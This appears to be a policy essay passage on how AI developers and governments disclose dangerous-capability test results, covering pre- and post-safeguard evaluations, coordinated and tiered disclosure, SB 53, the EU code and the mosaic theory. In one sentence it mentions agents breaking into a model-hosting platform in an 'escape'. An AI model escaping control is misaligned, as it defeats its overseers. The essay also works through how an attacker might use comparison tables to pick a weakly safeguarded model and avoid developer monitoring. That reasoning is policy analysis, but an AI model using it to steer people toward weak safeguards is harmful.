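Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, make a more technical case for disclosure. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call for developers to report two results for each model, one from a version that refuses nothing and one from a version with its safeguards on.

The researchers tested four models that were prominent in 2024. To estimate the models' ability, they used about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could be relevant to weapons. To test the safeguards, they had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. They then measured how often each model complied with these requests.

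| Model | Correct on multiple-choice questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | 10–15% |

A reader who saw only the first column would think o1 and GPT-4o equally risky, although GPT-4o complied at least three times as often. The second column alone would make o1 and Gemini look equally safe, but anyone who got past o1's safeguards would get much more expert help with chemistry than someone who did the same with Gemini. Users find prompts that get around safeguards, customers remove them by training the model further, and thieves may steal a copy that never had them.

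The right response also depends on how much ability counts as dangerous. If the limit is 60%, Bowen and colleagues would have OpenAI strengthen GPT-4o's safeguards before releasing it in any form. OpenAI could offer o1 through a controlled service, but would need to guard against theft and malicious retraining. The Claude and Gemini models might be safe enough to let anyone download them. If the limit is 80%, all four might be acceptable. GPT-4o's weak refusals would still be a warning for OpenAI's next model, which might be more capable. A test of ability alone would not have revealed them.

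The figures are rough, and Bowen and colleagues present them as an illustration. They had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they measured ability with multiple-choice questions mild enough that the models almost never refused, which gives only a lower bound. With 39 requests, the difference between 10% and 15% compliance is about two requests and could easily be chance. The gap between GPT-4o and the others is about 14 requests or more, which is much harder to explain by chance. These numbers don't describe the models of late 2026, but the reason for wanting both results still applies.

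The team also checked what developers had published and found that few had reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic reported results for a "low-refusal" version of Claude but didn't say how often that version refused, and it gave no results with the safeguards on. Meta's public account of its chemical and biological tests on Llama 3.1 was a single sentence saying that it had found no meaningful help for malicious actors. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation with its V3 model.

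Google reported dangerous capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place. But its cloud service let customers retrain the model on any data, which in the team's view made the safeguards trivial to remove. The results without safeguards, which Google left out, were therefore the relevant ones for a customer with bad intentions.

Independent testers could not fill the gap, because they too mostly tested versions with safeguards. Bowen and colleagues suspect the testers lacked access to anything else. Publishing what outsiders find is therefore not enough. Someone also has to give them, or a government institute, the version without safeguards.

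### What the UK institute publishes

A government can publish findings about dangerous AI capabilities while withholding the dangerous details, as UK AISI has done. In 2024 it assessed four leading models on hacking, chemistry, biology and the ability to act independently, and tested their safeguards. Bowen and colleagues note that it published the findings without naming the models.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers a longer period and draws on tests of more than 30 models. It compares models over time rather than ranking products. By the institute's account, models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2025, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024, and the length of the hacking tasks they could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. The institute's testers got round the safeguards of every system they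 examined, although this took much longer for some of the newer ones.

A reader can't learn from any of this how to carry out an attack, but a hospital or a bank can use it to see how quickly the threat is growing and to help decide whether a security upgrade can wait two years. It is less useful to a company choosing between two models, because an average across the field doesn't show which has the weaker safeguards. The institute continued to publish on hacking ability in 2026.

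### Scoring companies on openness

Outsiders can also compare how much developers disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use their models.

In the 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers revised their criteria between editions, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. But the revision can't explain the differences between companies within an edition, because they were all scored on the same criteria. IBM shows that a developer can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, so a company that discloses very little has usually chosen to do so.

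The index measures openness, not danger, so a developer could document a hazardous model thoroughly and score well. But a low score gives anyone relying on developers' own claims a reason to look for evidence elsewhere. Publishing the index also carries little risk, because knowing that a company is secretive about its training data doesn't help anyone make a weapon.

### A comparison can also guide a wrongdoer

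Opponents of publication can cite Bowen and colleagues' own table as evidence for their side. Like the invented table with Models A, B and C, it includes both scores and compliance rates. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how often each model would correctly answer a dangerous request: about 36% for GPT-4o, 9% for o1, 7% for Claude and 6% for Gemini. The researchers named the models, so in early 2025 someone looking for help with a chemical weapon could have seen that the one to try first was GPT-4o, which was on general sale.

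The usual reply, that publishers can release trends and comparisons without the methods, answers only part of the objection. Leaving out the prompts, transcripts and successful answers keeps dangerous instructions from spreading, but a wrongdoer needs only the name and the two percentages to choose a model.

Removing the models' names works better against that kind of reader. If a public finding showed that one of four leading models complied with half of the dangerous requests, legislators would still learn that safeguards vary widely. A wrongdoer would have to send dangerous requests to all four models to find the weak one, and might trigger the developers' account checks. But honest customers couldn't identify the weak model either, and its developer would face less pressure to fix it. Whether attackers use such comparisons is a separate, factual question.

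Publishers could also report only whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. With a threshold of 60%, readers would learn that o1 and GPT-4o were above it and the other two models were below it. They couldn't tell whether a model had barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it, and they wouldn't see any progress between one crossing and the next.

Bowen and colleagues accept limits of this kind. They treat a threshold report as the minimum the public should get. When publishing the full methods and results is too risky, they would let companies give them confidentially to government bodies such as AI safety institutes. The institutes would then write public summaries. This would let someone other than the developer check the claims, but it depends on having an institute that is free to publish.

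## The case for sharing it in tiers

Supporters of tiered access argue that each reader should get only as much detail as their purpose requires. A hospital's security team has to decide which of its systems to fix first. An official who may ask a company to delay a model needs the model's name and scores. Voters need to know whether the danger is growing and whether anyone is dealing with it. None of them needs the transcript of a successful break-in. Supporters say tiered access would preserve most of the public benefit of publication while limiting the material most helpful to an attacker to the few people who have a use for it.

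Summaries, redaction and vetted readers are the usual tools. The harder work is deciding who gets which version, and when.

### Coordinated disclosure

The fullest plan for doing this is Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, which O'Brien and colleagues published in June 2024 after interviewing 66 experts. They borrowed the idea from the software industry. Four Comcast employees recount in a paper for Aspen Digital that in the early years of computer security, researchers sometimes published a flaw as soon as they found it, companies sometimes denied it existed, and users suffered as a result. Since the late 1980s, the convention has developed that the finder reports the flaw privately, the company fixes it, and the details are published afterwards.

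O'Brien and colleagues wanted a similar sequence for the abilities of AI models:

1. A finder discovers the capability. This could be the developer, a testing firm it has hired, a government tester or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, ideally a government office, which sorts the reports and decides who needs to see them.
3. The coordinator passes serious reports to defenders. These include the agencies responsible for each kind of risk, AI companies, and businesses such as those that make DNA to order.
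4. The defenders prepare before the public hears.

A report would include the names of the model and its developer, how sensitive the information is, the results of all the dual-use tests run so far, the computing power used in training, and the safeguards planned or in place. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, because thieves could use them to build a competing system. Defenders would see less than the coordinator, which could hold back personal details and the specifics of companies' emergency plans.

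O'Brien and colleagues want developers to report by a deadline but don't specify its length. As precedents, they cite two American rules that give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyber incident and federal agencies one hour. Their plan would give defenders as much time as possible before publication, but none of its seven recommendations limits that time, so a delay can turn into permanent secrecy. Software researchers often avoid this by setting a fixed period, commonly 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the company has finished its patch.

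The plan includes two invented cases. In the first, a company finds partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure by itself. The coordinator sends the report to CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, which checks the result and alerts the National Security Council while the company tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find and patch holes in the infrastructure. A year later, a hostile state builds an equally capable model and achieves almost nothing with it.

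In the second case, academic researchers get a biological design tool to produce plausible designs for dangerous viruses, and forecasts suggest that many others could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. A defence laboratory confirms the finding. The responses include better screening of DNA orders, limits on who may use the tool, and work on vaccines. These are slower than the responses in the first case, and none fixes the problem as completely as a software patch, so the same few months of warning are less useful.

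Tiered sharing can work only if attackers don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. An unreleased model can meet both conditions. A popular open-weight model can meet only the first, and only until someone else runs the same test.

O'Brien and colleagues expected the coordinator to need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. That is cheap if even one report prevents a serious attack, but it covers only sorting the reports. The agencies that must act on them would need separate funding.

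### What became of the proposal

Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) proposed a shorter version to Congress in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*. They wanted the coordinator to be based in the Commerce Department's export-control office, which already received some test results from developers under an executive order signed by President Biden. They warned that the next administration might overturn that requirement. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025, and Congress had not created a replacement when he signed his own order in June 2026.

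That order revived part of the idea by giving the Treasury 30 days to set up the software-flaw clearinghouse that became GOLD EAGLE. Rosen and O'Brien describe the provision in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a commentary from the think tank where O'Brien works.

The 2024 plan, by contrast, covered what models can do. Suppose testers find that a new model can break into the control systems of water plants. The clearinghouse can take in the flaws the model exploited, but the finding about the model itself would go into the NSA's classified benchmarking process. The order provides for sharing those assessments with AI developers and researchers, but doesn't mention water companies. Under the 2024 plan, the coordinator would have sent the finding to a working group that could include water companies.

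The new arrangements are also narrower than the 2024 plan, which had working groups not only for hacking but also for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, deception, and models that escape human control. In the IAPS commentary, the researcher Theo Bearman asks officials to look beyond hacking when deciding which models to cover, and points out that outside evaluators have no apparent role in the benchmark. O'Brien asks the NSA to include models that companies build only for their own use. Companies often run their strongest models internally long before releasing them, and they never release some of them.

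### Sharing between institutes, testers and companies

Other schemes deal with one kind of reader at a time. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American testing institutes should tell their counterparts in other countries. The answer depends on whether the information includes company secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or threaten national security.

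If both answers are no, the institutes should share by default. Thurnherr puts testing standards, definitions of an AI incident and testing software in this group. If either answer is yes, they shouldn't share with the whole network, though they might tell a trusted ally. Detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies belong in this group, as do results for unreleased models. When the answer is unclear, the institutes decide case by case. Results from before a model's release move into this group once the model is out.

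Most capability information, including test results for released models, forecasts of future abilities and detailed test methods, falls into the middle group. Thurnherr's scheme therefore settles only the easy cases, and people still have to use their judgement on the disputed ones. Thurnherr accepts that the categories are too broad and wants later work to split them up.

Charnock and colleagues spell out what a company would tell outside testers at each of their three levels of disclosure.

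| Information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics included and excluded | Share of the data that is dual-use | Detailed make-up of the data and how the company filtered it |
| How the model will run | Its standing instructions and tools | Non-public tool settings | Design of the software around the model |
| The company's own tests | Assertions about the results | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and transcripts |
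| Safeguards | A list of them, with types of known weakness | Filter thresholds and measured performance | Direct access to the filters and the data used to train refusals |

Charnock and colleagues suggest that the minimal level might suit a minor update to an existing model, the substantial level a big jump in ability, and the comprehensive level a model whose release depends on the test results. But the company chooses the level, and they present that choice largely as a matter of how the company weighs accuracy against security. Testers also gain little from detailed information if they don't have time to use it. In 2025, UK AISI and the testing group Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

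McCaslin and colleagues designed the STREAM standard for the public version. It scores a company's report on 28 criteria, with a full point, half a point or nothing for each. A company doesn't lose the point for leaving out a hazardous detail if an independent body has seen the detail and vouches for it in the report. Such details include how to acquire a weapon, how to complete a critical step in an attack, and little-known facts about a particular pathogen. Readers then know that something is missing and that someone other than the developer has seen it.

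Developers also tell each other things they don't tell the public. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues found that companies held back from sharing because they feared losing trade secrets and didn't know whether competition law allowed them to swap test results. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This can be very useful because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on another's. But outsiders can't see what the members have shared, and a developer outside the Forum may get no warning.

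### Why some test questions stay private

Companies need not hide every question, even though some questions and model answers are dangerous in themselves and developers may train on any that circulate. Reed and colleagues argue that a company can publish a single example, redacted if necessary, and still keep most of the benefit of a private test. If a model memorised the answer to one published question from Anthropic's 33-question bioweapons test, its score could rise by at most 3 percentage points (1 ÷ 33), and readers would learn what kind of question the test contains. McCaslin and colleagues add that the company should say whether the example is typical, because an unusually hard one would make the whole test look harder than it is.

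A tester can also use published questions to detect memorisation. Suppose 10 of a test's 100 questions are public. A model that gets 9 of the public ones right but only 45 of the other 90 was probably trained on the public ones.

When test questions are private, outsiders can't find mistakes in the answer key. A report can reduce this problem by stating how many questions there are, who wrote them and whether a second expert checked the answers. An independent body can reduce it further by reading the whole test.

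### The rules in force

Two sets of rules already require developers to give different readers different versions of a document. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Signatories must write a framework for managing severe risks and a report on each model it covers. They must give both documents to the European Commission's AI Office and may redact only what national security law forbids them to share.

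The public gets a summary of the results and safeguards only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes publication the default. Developers of the most powerful models must publish a report when they release one, and the largest must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they cut and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.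 No outsider automatically receives that version, though the state attorney general, who enforces the law, could presumably demand it in an investigation.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and members of the public can't get those reports through a records request. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out names. The law covers so few companies that readers may still be able to tell which ones were involved. For example, if a summary mentioned agents breaking into a platform for hosting AI models, readers would recognize OpenAI's escape of July 2026.

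Companies also set their own rules. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, commits the company to regularly publishing risk reports with some parts removed. In certain circumstances, the company must also appoint outside reviewers, who see a complete or nearly complete copy and publish their own assessment.

| Document | What the public sees | Who can read the full version |
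|---|---|---|
| EU model report | A summary, where necessary | The AI Office, apart from cuts that national security law requires |
| SB 53 release report | The report with redactions and reasons | Nobody outside the company by right |
| SB 53 incident report | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | The Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to the governor, legislators and other agencies |
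| Anthropic risk report | The report with redactions | Reviewers that Anthropic appoints, in certain circumstances |

The EU's arrangement lets an outside official read the most, and SB 53 gives the public the clearest account of what is missing. A law that combined the two would let the public see where material was cut and let someone independent judge whether the cuts were necessary.

### One table for three readers

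An invented example shows how the tiers might work. A government institute tests three models on simulated attacks with their safeguards switched off, then tries to get round the safeguards on the two that are already on sale.

| | Model P (on sale) | Model Q (on sale) | Model R (due in three months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on hospital systems | 4 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Successful attacks on water-plant systems | 0 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
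| Successful attacks on bank systems | 2 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Time needed to get round safeguards | 40 hours | 3 hours | Not yet tested |
| Most common way into hospitals | Old passwords | Flaw in a patient-records program | The same flaw |

The institute also has transcripts and working attack code. It prepares three versions of the results.

| Item | Government reader | Hospital security teams | Public |
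|---|---|---|---|
| Model names | All three | Cut, because hospitals must defend against any model | Cut until Q's developer improves its safeguards, because the name would send attackers to Q |
| Model R | All results | "A stronger model is due within months"; the scores are company secrets | Cut until release, because rivals would learn how far its developer has got |
| Success by sector | All results | Hospital results only, because the rest don't affect their work | "The better model on sale succeeded about one time in five"; the breakdown would show attackers the softest target |
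| Safeguards | Both times | Cut, because only the developers can fix them | "Testers got round both"; the three-hour figure would tell attackers that a weak model was worth looking for |
| Records flaw | The program and the flaw | The program and how to protect it | Cut until a patch is available |
| Attack code | Cut, because a stolen copy would work at once; officials can view it at the institute | Cut, because they can protect the program without it | Cut permanently |

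Each version supports a decision. Officials can ask R's developer to delay the release until hospitals have fixed the flaw. The hospitals learn what to fix and roughly how long they have. Voters learn that the threat is serious and that the safeguards don't hold. Q's developer needs a fourth version, with the transcripts showing how the testers beat its safeguards.

A company choosing between P and Q can't tell from the public version that Q's safeguards are far weaker. The institute could reduce this harm by promising to publish the names on a fixed date, which would also give Q's developer a reason to strengthen the safeguards quickly.

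Readers can sometimes work out what the institute has cut. If the public version gave Q's exact total, 29 successes in 150 attempts, a hospital team that knew Q had succeeded in 21 of 50 attempts against hospitals could subtract and learn that it succeeded in only 8 of 100 against water plants and banks. Giving the total as "about one time in five" would make their estimate only slightly less exact. So someone has to compare the versions before any is released.

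### The central store as a target

The strongest objection to all these schemes is that they gather dangerous details in a few places where thieves know to look. The NSA, which now decides which models are dangerous enough for special treatment, has lost such material before. Between August 2016 and April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools widely attributed to the agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw.

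Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before EternalBlue became public. On 12 May attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on a computer and demanded payment. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. Europol estimated that the attack hit more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least a third of National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and other services. NHS England estimated that the trusts cancelled about 19,000 appointments.

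Critics of tiered access can fairly say that if the NSA couldn't keep its tools secret, an office with 15 staff probably won't do better. The episode also shows that warning defenders early has limits. Defenders had a patch for eight weeks before the attack, but the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found that all the infected health service organisations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows.

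The comparison fits some capability information much better than the rest. Anyone who downloaded EternalBlue could use it. Someone who stole the government version of the invented table would know which model and which hospital program to try, but would still have to get past Q's safeguards and make the attack work. Stolen transcripts and attack code would be nearly as dangerous as the NSA's tools, which is a good reason to treat them differently from scores.

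A similar argument is going on in Europe about software. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, often before they have a patch. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In an open letter in 2023, dozens of security specialists warned that this would give many government bodies a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal and governments could use for surveillance. They wanted manufacturers to report only after a fix was available.

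The final law allows the national team to delay passing on a report for good security reasons. In exceptional cases, ENISA initially receives only general information about the product and the attack. Defenders of the law can also argue that at least one attacker already knows about each of these flaws, so secrecy protects less than it seems to. But other attackers may not know about them, and a list would reveal many flaws at once.

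The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that hold the complete file. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of leaking its copy in a given year, independently of the others. If ten organisations hold the complete file, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If two hold the complete file and the other eight hold a harmless summary, the chance that the dangerous parts leak is about 4%. Sharing in tiers is therefore much safer than giving all ten organisations the complete file, though still riskier than not sharing it at all.

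The best remedy is for the coordinator to hold less information. O'Brien and colleagues want it to collect only what it needs to sort the reports, which could leave transcripts with the companies that produced them. Those companies have to guard the transcripts anyway, and no new copy would be created. But a coordinator with only brief reports may not be able to tell whether two companies have found the same problem.

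Charnock and colleagues list further precautions that other industries use: expiring accounts, logs of who opened which file, on-site reading rooms, and non-disclosure agreements. Governments have also used reading rooms for data on chemical plants. These measures make copying harder and help investigators after a leak. They do little against a reader who remembers the main idea, and a non-disclosure agreement won't deter a foreign spy.

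Time limits would also help. If the office had to publish or delete each report once defenders had fixed the problem, it would hold much less that could be stolen. Fixing a software flaw could take weeks. For a biological capability with no good defence, the office might have to keep the report for years.

### Deciding what to cut

Tiered access also depends on someone deciding what each reader may see, and existing rules leave that person a lot of freedom. The June 2026 order provides for sharing assessments "as appropriate". Thurnherr notes that the international network of institutes used the same words in its commitment to share. The EU's code calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers. Stelling and colleagues found the phrase again when they assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18% and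 the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework, but a breach is harder to prove when the framework is vague.

Dangerous facts are often embarrassing too. In the invented example, Q's developer would want to hide that testers beat its safeguards in three hours. It could truthfully say that publishing the figure would help attackers, but publishing it would also drive away customers. An outsider who sees only the redaction can't tell which reason mattered more. The same is true of the nearly blank pages that the White House science office released in September.

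Fixed criteria would make such cuts easier to judge. A rule might allow a cut only if the passage contained a working method, identified a weakness that nobody had fixed, or revealed something about an unreleased model. It could also require a reason and an expiry date for each cut. The three-hour figure would stay out of the public version only until the developer strengthened Q's safeguards or the date passed. The Comcast employees want something similar for early access to models that are good at hacking. They argue that the public should know who is eligible, who sets the rules and what happens to anyone who breaks them, even if the technical details stay private. Comcast runs communications networks and could benefit from early access, but smaller companies have even more reason to want the rules in writing.

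Officials can still interpret written criteria differently. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a scale that labels dangers low, medium or high, where one official might take "high" to mean about 10 deaths and another might take it to mean 1,000 or more. Criteria can also go out of date as models gain abilities that the drafters did not anticipate. An independent reader with access to the full version could correct both problems, but only if they could restore a passage as well as object to its removal. No outside reviewer has that power under SB 53 or the June order.

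## Does a collection reveal more than its parts?

If one entry in a table of test results is dangerous, such as a working method, an official can remove the danger by cutting that entry before publishing the table. According to the mosaic argument, the danger can also come from the combination of entries, so the table can help an attacker even if every entry passes inspection on its own.

### The mosaic argument

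Few people dispute that a collection can reveal more than its parts. In 2010 a federal appeals court applied this idea to police surveillance. Officers had tracked a man's car for about a month. Anyone on the street could have seen one of his journeys, but a month of them revealed his habits. In its ruling, which emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* quotes, the court compared this to the "mosaic theory" that the government often uses in national security cases.

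Problems arise when officials use the mosaic theory to justify withholding information. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls it uncontroversial as a fact about the world but observes that people usually offer it as an argument. According to Just Security, the US government has increasingly relied on it since September 2001 to resist freedom-of-information requests.

An agency might refuse to say how many desks it bought for an office, arguing that a foreign spy could combine the number with other facts to work out how many analysts study his country. The person who asked for the number can't refute this without knowing what else the spy has, and the agency won't list those facts because the list would help the spy. A lack of harm wouldn't disprove the agency's claim either, because it could credit the secrecy if it had withheld the number, or say that the spy hadn't combined the facts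 yet if it had released it.

In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), David Pozen, then a law student, accepted the basic idea of the mosaic theory but objected that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove. He wanted judges to examine agencies' claims more closely. The presenter of *Sum of Its Parts*, a WNYC Studios radio segment about the article, summarised him as arguing that the theory is by nature prone to abuse. Charles Davis, a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition, told Defense Media Network that the theory is so ambiguous that a government can use it to justify keeping almost anything secret.

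Someone who wants to withhold a table of AI results can answer this criticism better than the agency can, because they have all the entries in front of them. They can name the entries that combine and state what the combination reveals.

### The legal test for a compilation

American secrecy law requires something close to that. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the general rules for classifying information. Under section 1.7(e), officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an "additional association or relationship" that meets the order's usual standards and that the individual items don't reveal.

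The usual standards for classifying information are fairly demanding. The government must own, produce or control the information, which must fall into a listed category, such as vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that bear on national security. An authorised official must reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, officials must leave it unclassified.

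Model B, the invented model, nearly matched the strongest one in two areas but refused only half of harmful requests. If its scores appear in one document and its refusal rate in another, neither document reveals that B is the best choice for a wrongdoer. A table that combines them does, so it reveals an additional association. An official would still have to describe the damage, for example by explaining that the table leads people to a model on general sale that can troubleshoot work on a dangerous virus and often does so when asked. A statement that adversaries might misuse the table is probably too vague.

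The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide mistakes, spare an organisation embarrassment or restrain competition, so they couldn't keep the table secret merely because B's developer would lose customers. If only a small part of a document needs protection, they should move that part to a classified addendum whenever practicable. The order doesn't apply to a table that a university builds independently from published results, because the government neither owns nor controls it.

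LegalFix's *§ 1203.302*, a copy of a NASA regulation, defines a compilation as an aggregate of pre-existing unclassified items. If the compiler runs another test and adds the score, that score is new information, and officials have to judge it separately.

Section 1.7(e) is also narrower than the claims Pozen criticised. It applies to a compilation that officials can read and assess, whereas an agency opposing a records request often withholds a single item because a stranger might combine it with something else.

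### Protecting the key piece instead

Some classification specialists think even this rule goes too far. Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, argued that officials should not classify a compilation if every item in it is unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance. Quist was a classification officer at a nuclear site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and wrote when an earlier executive order was in force.

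Quist compared a secret to a photograph cut into puzzle pieces. If the photograph is secret, at least one piece must be secret too, or an adversary could collect them all and put them together. So when harmless-looking items add up to a secret, someone has mistakenly left a key piece unprotected. For example, officials had sometimes classified lists of the titles of secret defence projects, because a list revealed trends in research, but left each title unclassified. Quist wanted them to classify the titles, because otherwise an adversary could make the same list.

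In his view, when the government classifies only the list, it pays to protect something it can't keep from an adversary, and its staff take secrecy less seriously because they see it applied to information that anyone can assemble.

Quist also argued that releasing an unclassified item does no damage, so releasing a thousand of them does a thousand times zero, or zero. This argument is much weaker, because it assumes that the total damage is the sum of the damage from each item. Each half of a safe's combination is useless alone, but the two together open the safe. The puzzle argument works better here, because under it the owner would keep one half secret.

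Quist's rule makes an exception for compilations to which the compiler adds something, such as an expert's selection or comments. The official guidance he quotes describes four ways a collection can reveal more than its items. In a 1959 bulletin, the Atomic Energy Commission warned that a collection can link technical data to a particular secret programme, or can reveal a significant quantity or rate, as when someone adds up many small shipping records. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission added that it may be secret that a compilation is complete, or that it represents an official evaluation. Quist rejected a further exception for compilations that merely took a lot of effort to produce.

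### What a table of AI results adds

Each of these four effects can occur in a table of AI results. In the invented table below, the scores come from versions of the models with safeguards switched off, and the refusal rates come from the versions for sale.

| Model | Released | Attacks on websites | Attacks on industrial controls | Laboratory troubleshooting | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
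| D | January 2025 | 20% | 5% | 30% | 90% |
| E | July 2025 | 40% | 10% | Not tested | 60% |
| F | January 2026 | 60% | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| G | July 2026 | 80% | Not tested | 50% | 90% |

A wrongdoer can use the table to find the most capable model for a particular task. This takes only the column of names and the column for that task. For example, the laboratory column shows that F is the best model for laboratory work. Without that column, someone who wanted help in a laboratory might have picked G, because it is the newest model and the best at attacking websites. If a government institute produced the table, the reader also learns that an official evaluation supports the ranking, which makes it more reliable than a rumour on a forum.

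An attacker looking for a model with weak safeguards needs three columns: the names, the refusals and a task. The refusal column shows that E's safeguards are the weakest, but not whether E can do what the attacker wants. By the method used for Model B, E would carry out about 16% of harmful requests about websites (0.40 × 0.40) and G about 8% (0.80 × 0.10), so E is the better choice for an attacker even though G is twice as capable. The harm here comes from the association between the refusal and task columns, which a developer's separate reports on safeguards and ability might never reveal.

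A reader can work out the rate of progress from the release dates and a task column, without the names. The best score on websites rose by 20 points every six months. A criminal group that saw this might wait for the next model instead of hiring a hacker. But the group would learn roughly the same thing by trying each new model as it came out. A bank can also use the figures to plan its defences. The UK institute already publishes a trend of this kind.

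Finally, a table's empty cells can reveal gaps in testing. The table has no score for G on industrial controls. F succeeded in 40% of its attempts at them, and G is better than F at attacking websites, so an attacker might guess that G is good at this too and that its developer hasn't prepared safeguards. But an empty cell is much weaker evidence than a score. G may be useless at the task, the compiler may have missed a test, or the tester may have withheld the result. A missing column reveals more than an empty cell. If a thorough table covered every model and had no column for attacks on telephone networks, a reader could infer that testers had overlooked them.

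These differences affect what a publisher should cut. If the publisher removes only the refusal column, readers can't see what is special about E, and it looks like an outdated model that F beats on every task both have tried. In Quist's terms, the refusal rate is the key piece. But cutting it from the table doesn't help if E's developer publishes the same 60% figure in its own report.

### What a table saves an attacker

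An attacker without the table can test the models himself, so the table helps him only by shortening his search. For example, testing 12 models once on each of 10 tasks at $2 per trial would cost him $240. If the table pointed him to one model and he still tested it on all 10 tasks, he would spend $20. Having to spend the extra $220 wouldn't stop anyone serious about causing harm.

A trial can cost much more than $2, depending partly on how hard the answers are to check. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether a piece of code works. A novice who asks for help with a biology experiment may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake, and would then have to pay a specialist or try the experiment.

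| Situation | Models tried without the table | Models tried with it | Cost per trial | Saving over 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program checks each answer | 12 | 1 | $2 | $220 |
| A specialist checks each answer | 12 | 1 | $500 | $55,000 |
| A specialist checks each answer, but public rankings have cut the list to three | 3 | 1 | $500 | $10,000 |

A hostile state could easily pay $55,000, but a lone novice probably couldn't, and might not find a specialist willing to help at any price. For the novice, the table replaces expert judgement that he couldn't otherwise get. This is the best reason to be more careful with comparisons in biology than in hacking.

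The saving also shrinks when several models are good enough. Suppose any three of the 12 would do, and the attacker tries models in random order until he finds one of the three. He will need to try 3.25 models on average (13 ÷ 4), so at $500 per trial the table saves him $11,250. Knowing which model is best becomes less valuable as more models reach a dangerous level.

Any saving has to be compared with the cost of the rest of the attack. If equipment and staff cost $2 million, a saving of $55,000 is less than 3% of the total, so the table is unlikely to determine whether the attack goes ahead.

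An attacker who searches for a suitable model also risks getting caught, because developers watch for dangerous requests. If each developer has a 10% chance of noticing an attacker who tests its model, someone who tests all 12 has only about a 28% chance of escaping notice (0.9¹²), while someone who uses the table and tests one has a 90% chance. The table could therefore be a real help to a person who fears getting caught, even when trials cost $2. It would help less if most of the candidates were open-weight models, which he could run on his own computer without any developer watching.

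### The Pentagon's weapons reports

The clearest recent case of officials acting on the mosaic argument concerns tests of weapons rather than AI models, though AI was the reason they acted. American troops had gone to Vietnam with M16 rifles that jammed, and in 1983 Congress created an office in the Pentagon to check whether weapons work in combat conditions before they go into mass production. The office's annual reports describe, in unclassified terms, which weapons perform badly or are hard to maintain.

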